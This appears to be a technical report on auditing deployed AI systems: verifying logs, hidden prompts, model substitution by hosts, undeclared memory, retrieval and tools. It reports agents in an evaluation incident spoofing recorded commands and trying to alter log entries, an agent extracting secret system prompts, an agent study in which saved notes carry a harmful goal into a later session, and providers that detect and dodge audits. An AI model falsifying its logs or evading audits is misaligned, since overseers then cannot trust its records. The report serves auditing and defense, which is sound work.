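If the benefits assistant's software pastes in an old note without logging it, the remaining log entries still form an unbroken chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) compares two possible histories to prove that no check of the operator's log alone can detect the omission.

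Suppose the operator claims that every call in March used the declared prompt. The operator's log would be the same if this were true or if there had been one more call, with a different prompt, that the software didn't log. Any rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict in both cases, so it can't safely confirm the claim. Signatures and checkpoints don't help, because the missing call doesn't change them.

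For the same reason, such a claim is easier to refute than to confirm. One genuine record of a call with the wrong prompt refutes it. To confirm it, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any such call, normally a record that the operator doesn't write.

Zhao illustrates this with a fictional agent that sends email for a firm. The agent's signed and chained log contains three external emails with attachments and passes every check. The firm's mail gateway, which all its external email must go through, recorded four from the agent's account. Zhao calls the fourth email "undecidable" because a person might have sent it from the same account. The auditor should report this uncertainty and name what would have settled it, such as a record of which program sent the email.

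Some experimental evidence supports keeping a second log. Zhao cites a preprint in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the records kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over those records flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the chain's failure is what one would expect from the proof.

Fabricated entries are also a practical concern. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, models broke out of an evaluation. Gertler and colleagues report that the independent investigation found the agents had shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the commands they executed. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such spoofing, all of it small in scale. Agents also tried to alter earlier entries, but the investigators did not establish that any attempt had succeeded.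 An agent's log should therefore be kept where the agent cannot modify it, and something other than the agent should record what its commands did.

For the benefits assistant, the provider could keep the second record. The auditor would compare the request numbers in the two logs. The operator may have invented any request that appears only in its own log and omitted any that appears only in the provider's. If the operator logged 10,000 requests in March and the provider received 10,400, the auditor would ask about the other 400. They might have come from a test program that shares the account, so she would need the provider's copy of their text, or at least its digest, to learn which prompt they used.

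This comparison would not reveal text that the provider itself adds. To detect that text, the auditor would need evidence from inside the provider's systems that the provider can't easily alter, such as an attested machine's record of each complete input.

### What OpenAI's system_fingerprint shows

Providers return some information about their systems with each answer. The most detailed example is probably `system_fingerprint`, the short string that Ristea and Mavroudis tried to use as a stable reference. OpenAI says it identifies the "backend configuration", roughly the provider's side of the system. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, tells customers to monitor it for changes in the backend.

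Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in groups of 100 from one account in the United States, over a stable internet address. Every request used the same prompt, a fixed random seed and a temperature (the degree of randomness) of zero. Since nothing on their side changed, they attribute any variation in the code to OpenAI's systems.

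| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the steadiest of the dated model names, which are supposed to refer to fixed versions, returned 37 codes. An auditor who compared the codes from two answers would usually find a difference and could take it as a sign of change. If pⱼ is the share of answers with code j, the probability that two randomly chosen answers have the same code is Σpⱼ². This sum can't be larger than the largest share, so for gpt-4o-2024-05-13 it is at most 18.8%. The codes would therefore differ in more than four out of five such comparisons, and in more than nine out of ten for gpt-4.1.

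An auditor might be able to use a large collection of codes to work out which dated version an undated name reaches. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or 94% of the dated version's codes. According to OpenAI's documentation, the undated name did lead to the August version at the time. The May and November versions of GPT-4o shared no codes with any other name.

The study counted codes and did not compare answers, so it does not show that the models' behaviour changed. A new code might mean new weights or a new system prompt, but it might also mean a different type of processor or a routine software update. OpenAI has not published the code's precise meaning. A count of codes can't establish Ristea and Mavroudis's conclusion that even the dated names do not lead to a stable configuration, because they define a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially*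 different configurations. Their narrower conclusion, that the code is not a stable reference, is well supported.

They also treat this variation as noise that any behavioural test of a hosted model has to tolerate. A test that flagged every small difference between servers would be useless, even if each difference was real.

An unchanged code is not good evidence of an unchanged system either, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether editing a hidden prompt changes the code. Operators should still log the code where they can, because doing so takes almost no effort. But OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not include it.

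### Finding an influence that left no entry

An auditor who suspects an unlogged input can change that input, keep everything else the same, and check whether the system does something different. In *CascadeLedger*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this method on a *cascade*, a system that tries a cheap model first and calls a more expensive one only when necessary.

The cascade answered school mathematics questions. A program called a router sent each question to a small model. If the small model's confidence was low, the router could use part of its budget to request a check of the answer's format and then a larger model's answer. The router was allowed to use only the question, the results it had already received, its remaining budget, and information about which services were available.

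Hu and colleagues had generated and stored all the models' answers in advance, so a faulty router could read the larger model's answer, or even the correct answer, before deciding whether to pay, which would make the cascade look better than it is. The researchers built four faulty routers that cheated in this way without logging it. One read the correct answer, two read results they had not yet paid for, and one read the future state of the queue. Apart from the missing reads, their logs looked normal.

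The test replays a run up to one of the router's decisions and makes a twin of it. Everything the router may use is the same in both, but one hidden item is different. With s for the permitted information, H and H′ for the two versions of the hidden information, ξ for the random draws and π for the router's choice, an honest router satisfies

π(s, H; ξ) = π(s, H′; ξ)

If the choice changes when only the hidden item has changed, the router must have used that item, whatever its log contains.

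Hu and colleagues compared this test with several checks of the log. Some of the faults they introduced had left traces in the log, such as a wrong price or a swapped entry, and others were unlogged reads:

| Check | Faults with traces in the log | Unlogged reads |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, number of calls and cost | 0% | 0% |
| Format of the entries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Format and digests | 57.5% | 0% |
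| Format, digests, order, payments and budget | 99.8% | 0% |
| All of these plus the hidden-input test | 99.8% | 99.8% |

None of the checks raised a false alarm on fault-free runs. The zeros in the last column follow from the design, since the faulty routers wrote normal logs, but they show that a normal-looking log is weak evidence of what a router read. Accepting a faulty run, with its unlogged reads, also changed the conclusion about which routing method to prefer in 268 of 768 comparisons.

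The 99.8% detection rate for unlogged reads comes from a test that varied the same kinds of hidden information the faulty routers had used, so it may not hold for other kinds. In a harder case, the router's choice changed only when two hidden items changed together. Changing one item at a time found none of these faults, while changing both found 99.3%. A clean result therefore applies only to the inputs, and combinations of inputs, that the testers changed.

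The results also held for faults that Hu and colleagues had not designed. They collected 128 real faults from eight public software projects. Checks of the log found 78.1% of them, and adding the hidden-input test raised this to 99.2%. However, they included only faults that they could reproduce and that fell within the scope of their audit.

Random choices can cause false alarms. Among fault-free pairs of runs, 7.9% diverged when each run made its own random draws, and none diverged when both runs used the same draws. The method also assumes that the auditor can trust the program that records and replays the runs.

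If the log contains no memory reads but the benefits auditor suspects that old notes affect the advice, she could use the same approach on a test copy of the assistant. She would ask about the part-time job with an empty store of notes, and again after adding a note that the claimant is not entitled to housing support. If the assistant's next action changed and the note was the only difference between the two tests, the note must have reached it.

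She probably couldn't control the randomness in a hosted model's answers. Microsoft makes a "best effort" to answer identical requests the same way but does not guarantee it. She would therefore have to ask each version of the question many times and compare how often the assistant denied the claim. If it did so in 4 of 100 answers with the empty store and 45 of 100 with the note, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If the rates were about the same, she could say only that this note had no large effect on this question.

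## What outputs reveal about hidden prompts

An auditor of a finished product may have only the system's answers to work with, without logs or token counts. She can ask the system what its instructions are or compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Asking takes one message and may produce the text of a hidden prompt. A comparison takes hundreds of messages and can show only that something differs, but it doesn't rely on the model's description of itself.

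### Asking the system for its instructions

A model can repeat its system prompt as easily as the user's question, because both are part of its input. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's, but this training often fails. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) measured how often by giving each of 363 models on OpenRouter a system prompt with a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code.

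At least one attempt extracted the code from 296 of the models, or about 82%. Another 50 did not reveal it, and 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio. A leak counted only if the output contained the exact code, which no model could have guessed because it was 16 random characters.

Operators should not rely on a prompt staying secret. But the result is less helpful to an auditor than it looks, because the researchers wrote the secret themselves and could recognise it, whereas an auditor who suspects a hidden prompt doesn't know what text to look for.

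Instructions that a system recites may be invented, because a language model can write a plausible system prompt on request whether or not it has one. It can also mix real lines with made-up ones, and the operator may have instructed it to give a false account. Lin and colleagues left questions such as "What is your model version?" out of their tests of ten gateways because an operator can easily fake the answer through the system prompt and because the answers were inconsistent across gateways.

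A denial is also unreliable, since "I have no special instructions" could be true, mistaken or something the model was instructed to say. A model may refuse because of its training, even when it has no prompt to protect. A failed attempt also doesn't mean that the next one will fail. In the study by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, after several known techniques had been tried, the agent ran unattended for about five and a half hours and got the code from 59 more models, which would otherwise have been counted as secure.

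The auditor needs a second source to check the recited text against. The date that GPT-5 gave Willison was good evidence because he could check it. For the benefits assistant, she could count the tokens in the recited text. If the total, including any markers, was 580, it would match the unexplained surplus, and an invented prompt would be unlikely to have that length. If the operator had published a salted digest of its full prompt and given her the salt, she could hash the recited text with the salt and check whether it matched the prompt exactly. Getting the same words in several fresh conversations also helps, though a model may invent the same text repeatedly.

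### Comparing answers with a reference

A *reference* is a trusted copy of the system, here the declared model with the declared prompt, tools and settings. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference gives answer y to question x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the served system. The *null hypothesis* is that both sets of answers come from one distribution:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

for every test question x and every answer y. The auditor can't see these probabilities, only samples of answers. She therefore picks a statistic that measures how far apart the samples are, and works out how large it would get by chance if the null hypothesis were true.

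A *permutation test* does this by shuffling. Suppose the benefits operator has secretly added "Keep answers under 100 words". The auditor asks about the part-time job four times on each system and counts the words:

| System | Words in each answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 120, 130, 140, 150 | 135 |
| Served | 70, 80, 90, 95 | 83.75 |

The means differ by 51.25 words. If the null hypothesis were true, the labels "reference" and "served" would be arbitrary, so all 70 ways of assigning four of the eight answers to the reference would be equally likely. Only two of them give a difference of at least 51.25 words: the actual split and the same split with the labels swapped. The *p-value* is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, so she would conclude that the systems differ.

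A single answer that didn't follow the instruction could have changed this result. If one 95-word answer had been 125 words long, the difference would have been 43.75 words. Four of the 70 splits give a difference at least that large, so the p-value would have been 5.7%. With only three answers from each system, there are 20 splits, so the p-value could not fall below 10%, however different the systems were.

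A p-value of 2.9% means that two identical systems would produce a difference at least this large in 2.9% of such experiments. It is not the probability that the systems are the same. The result also depends on which statistic is compared. A test based on word counts would miss an instruction that changed the advice but not its length.

### Three statistics

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. Their test takes pairs of answers to the same question and counts the positions at which both have the same character. If k̄ is the average count over all such pairs, the statistic is

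D = k̄(reference, reference) + k̄(served, served) − 2k̄(reference, served)

D is close to zero when answers from different systems are as similar to each other as answers from the same system. To see how much D varies by chance, the auditor can compute it on many fresh pairs of samples from the reference alone, or shuffle the labels as above.

In simulations with 25 questions and ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They concluded that 11 served different distributions from Meta's published weights.

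Model Equality Testing matches characters by position, which makes it sensitive to trivial changes. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that one host left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. The test flagged that host in every trial, but in only 21% of trials after the researchers restored the space.

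Their own test measures how unusual each served answer would be for the reference, a local copy of the model. They send 100 different prompts to the served system once each and to the local copy 100 times each. For every answer, they use the local copy to find each token's position in its ranked list of likely next tokens. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these positions. They then rank the served answer's score among the 100 reference scores for the same prompt, expressing the rank as a number r between 0 and 1.

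If the systems match, the ranks should be evenly spread, with about ten of the 100 served answers in the lowest tenth. If a hidden prompt makes the answers unusual, the ranks bunch together. With the n ranks sorted from smallest to largest as r₁ to rₙ, the *Cramér–von Mises* statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

Statisticians know how ω² varies when the spread really is even, so this test needs no shuffling.

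AgentProv, the test that Wang and colleagues proposed alongside their token scan, examines a model's choice of tools rather than the wording of its answers. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks. For example, the auditor may ask it to schedule a team meeting and offer four calendar tools with different names but identical descriptions. Models have fairly stable preferences in such cases, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training. The auditor runs 20 of these situations 50 times each, shuffling the order of the tools every time.

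For each tool in each situation, she subtracts the tool's share of the choices on one system from its share on the other and squares the difference. The statistic is the sum of these squares. She then shuffles the labels within each situation 1,000 times to see how large the sum gets by chance. With these 1,000 queries per system, AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs among 36 open models and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself. With half as many queries, it still told apart 99.84% of the pairs.

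### The same weights with a different prompt

All three tests are good at noticing that a model has been replaced, but a hidden prompt can look like a replacement. Wang and colleagues took five small open models and changed only the system message, then compared each model with itself running without one. Since the weights were identical, any finding of substitution was false:

| System message | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
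|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service prompt, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All false findings | 67% | 53% | 7% |

The first row is surprising, though a blank system message can change more than one token of the input. The chat template adds markers around the message, and some templates drop their default system prompt when the request supplies its own. Model Equality Testing was also more sensitive here than in its original simulations because this experiment used 50 answers per question instead of ten.

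These results show that a sentence added to the prompt could have caused some of the 11 Llama endpoints to be flagged, so it would be a mistake to cite them all as cases of altered or substituted weights. Gao and colleagues claimed only that the distributions differed, and that claim still holds.

The false findings are errors if the auditor wants to verify only the model, since a test that ignores prompts suits that purpose better. A test that reacts to prompts is better suited to verifying the declared configuration, and Zhu and colleagues counted the same sensitivity as a success. They added three jailbreak prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules, to each of two models and varied the share of requests that got the altered version. Averaged over all shares from none to all, their test detected the change 86% to 90% of the time.

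An auditor who runs both kinds can narrow down the cause:

| Text-based test | Tool-choice test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | No difference | Nothing detectable on these questions |
| Difference | No difference | A changed prompt, template or setting, or mild compression of the weights |
| Difference | Difference | Another model, or a prompt strong enough to change tool choices |
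| No difference | Difference | Changed handling of tools, or chance |

The pattern in the second row is typical of a hidden prompt but isn't proof of one. In one of two trials with weights compressed to 4 bits, both text-based tests found a difference and AgentProv did not. A host that had compressed the model this way could therefore be mistaken for one that had added a sentence to the prompt.

AgentProv's 7% false-finding rate is also uncertain. It comes from one false finding in 15 comparisons, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 30%. In a further experiment with six models, a safety preamble caused no false findings, but instructions from an agent framework caused two. Prompts that discuss tools are probably the hardest case, and the benefits assistant's prompt may well discuss its two tools.

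Wang and colleagues also ran the tests on nine live OpenRouter endpoints, five of which had shown a token surplus. Model Equality Testing flagged all five, the rank-based test flagged four, and AgentProv flagged one. The researchers consider this consistent with hidden prompts misleading the text-based tests. But each text-based test also flagged three of the four endpoints without a surplus, so the surpluses explain little of the disagreement. Nobody outside the hosts knows which verdicts were right.

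AgentProv also requires the auditor to supply her own tool definitions, which she can do through an API but not through the chat window of a finished product. To use it on the benefits assistant, she would need the operator to let her add test tools. Otherwise, she would have to settle for a text-based test.

### Testing for a particular prompt

If the auditor already has the declared prompt, she can ask whether the service uses that one. Levin and colleagues addressed this in a 2025 paper called *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* *Don't Change My View* (2025), which adapts their method to look for ideological bias, describes the test as follows:

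1. Collect several answers to each of a set of questions from the model with the known prompt, and the same number from the service.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding of its meaning, and average the embeddings for each system.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
4. For each question, pool the answers, split them at random into two groups of the original size, and compute the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
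5. Conclude that the prompts differ if the real similarity is lower than nearly all the shuffled ones.

This permutation test is like the one with word counts, but its statistic is sensitive to meaning. It compares prompts only if both sets of outputs come from the same model. If the benefits operator had kept its prompt and switched models, the test could also detect a difference.

If the test finds no difference, the prompts may still differ in ways that these questions didn't reveal. A hidden instruction about savings would affect answers about savings and perhaps nothing else, so the auditor should include questions on every topic where a change would matter. Embeddings may also change very little when a number in an answer changes. "You may have up to £6,000 in savings" and "You may have up to £16,000 in savings" have nearly the same embedding, although the difference matters to a claimant.

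A recited prompt needs confirmation from a second source, which the test could provide. The auditor would add the recited text to her reference and run the comparison again. If the original difference disappeared, the recited text would probably be close to the real prompt, or at least have much the same effect.

*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) describes a related method that looks for copied prompts with only 25 queries. The paper measures accuracy by *AUC*, the probability that a real copy scores higher than an unrelated prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.876 when both systems used the same model. When the models differed, it averaged 0.725, which is too low to support an accusation against an operator.

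The method is also easy to defeat. On one benchmark of short classification tasks, adding a sentence that asked for a formal tone lowered the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547. The paper advises against using the method on anyone likely to know about it. Someone could also keep nearly all of a prompt and make it look like a different one by changing its tone, so a large change in style gives an auditor only weak evidence of a large change in instructions.

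### Shadow APIs

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons to study *shadow APIs*. These services resell access to commercial models in places where the developers don't offer it, and they don't document where their answers come from. The researchers found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers.

They examined three services in detail, with eight models each, using LLMmap, which identifies a model by sending it a fixed set of questions and finding the closest match in a database of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more matched the right model but were unusually far from it. At two services, for instance, the endpoint advertised as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

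In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. A seller trying to save money would have little reason to do that, so some of these four may be fingerprinting errors rather than cheating. Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports a claim about the model but doesn't prove it.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are perhaps the most relevant to configurations. LLMmap identified the model correctly at all three services, but on a set of medical examination questions the model scored about 37% through the services and 84% through Google's own API. An auditor who had checked only the model's identity would have passed all three services. Zhang and colleagues do not settle on a cause. One guess is that the services share a supplier or a setting, such as less reasoning before each answer,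 since their scores were almost the same.

The shadow APIs also distorted safety tests. Under one kind of attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs, so a researcher using one of them would have reported that the model was safer than it was.

A text-based test could miss even large differences. Through one service, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 percentage points lower than the official version on a set of competition mathematics problems. Model Equality Testing detected no significant difference on the same benchmark, possibly because a wrong final number may change only a few characters of an answer. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues had found that differences in the test's statistic explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy.

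Zhang and colleagues measured the methods' error rates on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substituted model. LLMmap missed 5% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest runs. Model Equality Testing missed 18.7% and wrongly flagged 4.7%. That 4.7% is far below the 67% in the experiment with system messages, but the two don't conflict, because this testbed varied the model and not the prompt. Its results are therefore little evidence about honest services that add text of their own.

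### What makes a reference trustworthy

A comparison is only as reliable as its reference. For an open model, the auditor can run the published weights but must decide which differences to accept. Gao and colleagues used two references, the full-precision weights and a common half-precision version, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Without the second reference, they might have flagged hosts for using half precision, which is a standard engineering choice.

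When a reseller offers a closed model, the developer's official API can serve as the reference. Wang and colleagues used AgentProv to compare nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's own API and found no difference for any of them. The rank-based test is harder to use on closed models because it needs the reference's probabilities for each token, so Zhu and colleagues restrict it to open models.

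The auditor can't check the official API against itself, because any text the provider adds to every request cancels out, as it does when she compares token counts. Answers saved from an earlier month would let her test whether the service had changed since then, but not whether it matched its declaration, unless someone had verified the configuration at the time, for example by attestation.

The served assistant and the reference must also have the same settings and date line. Otherwise, a text-based test may detect only that the served assistant picks its words with more randomness, or that the two sets of answers came from different days.

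### Providers that recognise the test

A provider could detect test questions and send them to the genuine system. The questions are easy to spot if they come from a public test set or are repeated 50 times in a row. To avoid both problems, Zhu and colleagues' test draws its prompts from real conversations between people and ChatGPT and sends each one only once. They have not tried it against a provider that knows the method, and such a provider might pick out the prompts most likely to expose it.

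The usual defense against a model trained on the test questions is to write new questions and keep them private. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations. AgentProv could not distinguish the copy from the original in those situations, but it did in 12 that the copy had not seen (p = 0.013). Describing the original's usual choices in a substitute model's prompt did not help the substitute pass either.

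Private questions work less well against a provider that cheats only some of the time. When Wang and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, AgentProv no longer detected the substitution once GPT-4o handled half the requests. For GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, detection failed once the larger model handled 40%. They say this limits the benefit of cheating, which seems generous, since a provider could still save money on half or more of its requests. A larger sample would detect smaller shares of substituted answers but cost more.

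For the benefits assistant, the auditor could base new questions on situations that real claimants describe, ask them from ordinary accounts over several weeks, and never publish them. The operator then could not easily tell her from a claimant. She should also save some questions for later audits, because an operator that keeps logs will have every question she has sent.

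## Detecting undeclared memory, retrieval and tools

A hidden prompt is usually part of every request, so an auditor can find signs of it with almost any message. Undeclared memory, retrieval and tools are harder to find because their content changes and may reach the model on only a few requests. Suppose the benefits assistant kept undeclared notes, including one from a landlord's letter that a claimant was not entitled to housing support. The software might add this note to the input only when that claimant asked about housing. The auditor could send questions from her own account for a month without finding any unexplained tokens.

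She could also be testing the wrong interface. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) had to audit the long-term memory of five commercial assistants through the companies' websites, because their APIs did not offer the same memory feature. An evaluation through the API would have missed it. Companies can also remove the feature. Meta AI and Perplexity, both on the researchers' first list, dropped long-term memory during the study.

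### Written, retrieved and shown

A saved note goes through three stages before it can affect an answer. Software *writes* it to a store, *retrieves* it for a particular request, and *shows* it to the model by adding it to the input. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, a different team from the one behind AgentProv, follow single notes through these stages by their ID numbers. For a note m and a request q, let W be 1 if the store contains m, R be 1 if the software retrieves m for q, and E be 1 if m enters the model's input for q. Each is otherwise 0. Then

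E ≤ R ≤ W

The notes shown to the model are a subset of those retrieved, which are a subset of those written. An assistant might hold 40 notes about a claimant, retrieve the five that best match his question, and show the model only three because a filter removed the other two.

An auditor needs different evidence for each stage:

| Stage | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Written | The contents of the store, or a log of writes | Whether any request used the note |
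| Retrieved | A log of reads that includes the note's ID | Whether the note entered the input |
| Shown | The complete input of that request | Whether the note affected the answer |

If an answer contains a detail that existed only in the note, the note must have gone through all three stages. If the detail is missing, the auditor learns much less, because a model can read a note without mentioning it. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving four models the same questions with and without certain notes. Some of the notes were relevant but should not have been used, for example because they belonged to another person. Only one model was detectably more likely, by about 16 percentage points, to repeat the content of such a note when it was in the input. This part of the test used only four scenarios, so it could have missed smaller effects in the other models.

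### Planting a phrase

An auditor without access to the store or the logs can put a fact that exists nowhere else into one session and look for it in the next. With the benefits assistant, she could do this as follows:

1. She invents a fact that no model could guess, such as a landlord called Osric Pellanvale.
2. She mentions the name in an ordinary question about rent and ends the session.
3. She waits a day, in case the software writes its notes after the conversation.
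4. She opens a new session on the same account and asks for a draft letter to her landlord, without giving any part of the name.
5. She repeats the test on other accounts, with a different name for each.

If the draft begins "Dear Mr Pellanvale", something carried the name into the new session. The system may have kept a store of notes, the provider may have saved the whole conversation, or the app on her phone may have sent the old messages again. Any of these would contradict the operator's declaration of no persistent memory. The software may instead have never closed the first session, so she should check that it treated the second as new.

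If the draft leaves the name blank, the software may have failed to save the name, failed to retrieve it, or shown it to a model that didn't use it. Some systems save only certain kinds of fact, or save more when a message contains a word such as "remember". Jarin and colleagues found that Copilot stored 39.8% of the planted facts after ordinary conversations and 65.1% after the researchers pasted in text containing such words. The auditor should therefore plant several kinds of fact, some in messages with these words and some in messages without them.

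She should also ask for the letter from a new account that has never received the name. If the name appears there too, the assistant may share memory between users, or the provider may have linked her accounts through her device. If it appears only in the first account's letter, the memory probably belongs to that account. If it appears in neither, the new account adds little evidence, and the provider may have switched memory off for new users.

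A fresh account is most useful when the planted fact is easy to guess. An assistant that describes a claimant as divorced may have guessed, and the fresh account shows how often it guesses correctly. The auditor should not keep probing the same account, because once the assistant has repeated a planted name, that answer is part of the history and could be the source of its next answer.

The same design can detect instructions that pass between sessions. In the first session of *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent has a harmful goal, such as deleting a folder of documentation, and a tool for saving notes, but no way to reach the goal. The second session has a neutral system prompt and an unrelated task, but the agent can now delete the folder. Only the saved notes carry over. If the agent deletes the folder, the notes are the likely cause, though the second session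 must also be run with empty notes to rule out that the agent would have deleted it anyway.

### Shuffling and resetting

Memory can also carry information from one evaluation question to another without anyone planting it. Suppose one test question comes from a claimant with £20,000 in savings, and another asks about housing support without mentioning savings. If the assistant has no memory and each question has its own session, the order of the questions should make no difference. The auditor can run the whole set several times in different random orders and compare the answers about housing support from before the savings question with those from after it.

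If the assistant refuses support more often in the later answers, it probably remembered the savings. The provider might instead have changed the system partway through, but that would affect all the later answers regardless of what came before them, so running two orders side by side helps to separate the two explanations. If the order makes no difference, the assistant may still have a memory that is updated overnight, after the test, or one that affects every answer in the same way.

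In a reset test, the auditor runs the questions twice, once without resets and once resetting the system to its starting state before each question. A full reset clears the saved notes and conversation history and restores any files the system can edit. If the two runs give different answers, the system probably carried information over from one question to another. But a reset can also change other things, such as returning settings to their defaults, so the auditor should compare the settings as well.

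If the two runs give the same answers, either nothing carried over or the reset didn't work. To find out which, the evaluator can plant a phrase, reset the system and ask for the phrase. The commercial assistants that Jarin and colleagues tested often failed this check.

### What commercial assistants kept

Jarin and colleagues invented two people and gave each about 83 personal facts, with unusual values so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them. In June and July 2026 they worked these facts into conversations on free accounts. They then deleted the chat history, kept the saved memories, and looked for the facts in three ways. They read the list of memories that the product shows its user, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each fact separately. These are the shares of the facts that they found after ordinary conversations:

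| Assistant | Visible list | General question | Separate questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 59.0% |

The researchers summarise this by saying that visible memory reveals about 20% less than the assistants store. That figure is a difference in percentage points and understates the gap. On average, separate questions recovered 42% of the facts, while the visible lists contained 21%. An auditor who recorded only the visible list would have left out half of what she could have found by asking.

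Even separate questions missed some facts. Copilot once denied having the user's birth date when asked directly, but gave it in response to a more manipulative prompt. Replika revealed no health facts when the researchers asked for them directly, but used them in every task that required them. A task that requires a remembered fact, such as writing a letter to the user's landlord, may therefore be a better probe than asking for the landlord's name.

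The researchers also deleted everything, chat history and saved memories alike. They waited 48 hours, because companies warn that deletion can take time, and asked again. The next table gives the share of direct questions that each assistant answered with the correct fact:

| Assistant | Saved memories kept | Everything deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
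| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% |

Deleting the saved memories made little difference for ChatGPT and Copilot. This also makes the first table harder to interpret, because some of the facts that seemed to come from a hidden store of memories may have come from chat history that the researchers thought they had deleted.

Jarin and colleagues conclude that all five assistants leak facts after deletion. The evidence is strong for ChatGPT and Replika, which also leaked facts that the researchers had planted in pasted text, but weaker for Claude. Language models judged the answers, and the better of the two judges was wrong about 1% of the time on a human-checked sample, so Claude's rate of 0.6% could consist entirely of judging errors. Claude's 5.0% rate in the pasted-text version is harder to dismiss.

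Copilot's results are difficult to explain. It stored more facts from the pasted text than from ordinary conversations, but after deletion it answered only 1.9% of direct questions about the pasted text correctly, compared with 23.8% for the conversations. If deletion never worked, both rates should have been high. Deletion may have worked only some of the time, or Microsoft may have changed the product between the two tests. Lucky guesses could also have affected the rates, because there were only two invented people and some of the leaked facts, such as relationship status and alcohol use, have only a few likely values.

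Pressing "delete" does not reliably reset the system, so an auditor is safer using a new account, provided she has checked for memory shared between accounts.

### Testing for retrieval

Retrieved text comes from outside the conversation, so the auditor has to plant her fact there. She could publish a web page saying that an invented benefit, the Harrowmere Winter Rent Grant, pays £137 a month, and then ask the assistant how much the grant pays. If it answers £137, the figure almost certainly came from her page. She can confirm this by changing the figure on the page to £164 and asking again in a new session.

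A correct answer shows that the text reached the model, but not by which route. For example, one of the assistant's two declared tools might search the web when it can't find a benefit in its own tables. The operator's statement that the assistant has no web access would then be wrong, even though the assistant has no separate search tool. The auditor should also use a plain browser, because some have built-in features that pass the text of open pages to an assistant.

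An assistant that can't describe the grant may still have web access. A search engine can take weeks to list a new page, and the assistant may read only government sites or search only for certain questions. The auditor can avoid the wait for a listing by putting the page's address in her question, with a different random ending each time. Her web server's log will then show whether anything opened that exact address, and when. She also needs the invented figure to appear in the answer, because a visit alone doesn't prove that the model read the page. Chat apps open links to create previews, and security software opens them to check for malware.

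An evaluator can't add a page to an operator's private document store. The operator could add a test document for her, but it would then know what she was looking for. She could instead ask the system about a real rule that changed last week. A correct answer would suggest retrieval, although the operator might have copied the new rule into the system prompt. An out-of-date answer would be weak evidence against retrieval, because the store might be out of date.

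### Testing for tools

Because a tool can act outside the conversation, the auditor should request an action whose result she can check herself. She might ask the benefits assistant to email a summary to an address she has just created, with a random word in the subject line. If the email arrives with that word, a program must have sent it in response to her request. An email without the word could be a transcript that the operator's website sends to every visitor without involving the model. A reply of "I've sent the email" is not evidence of a tool, because a model can write that sentence without one.

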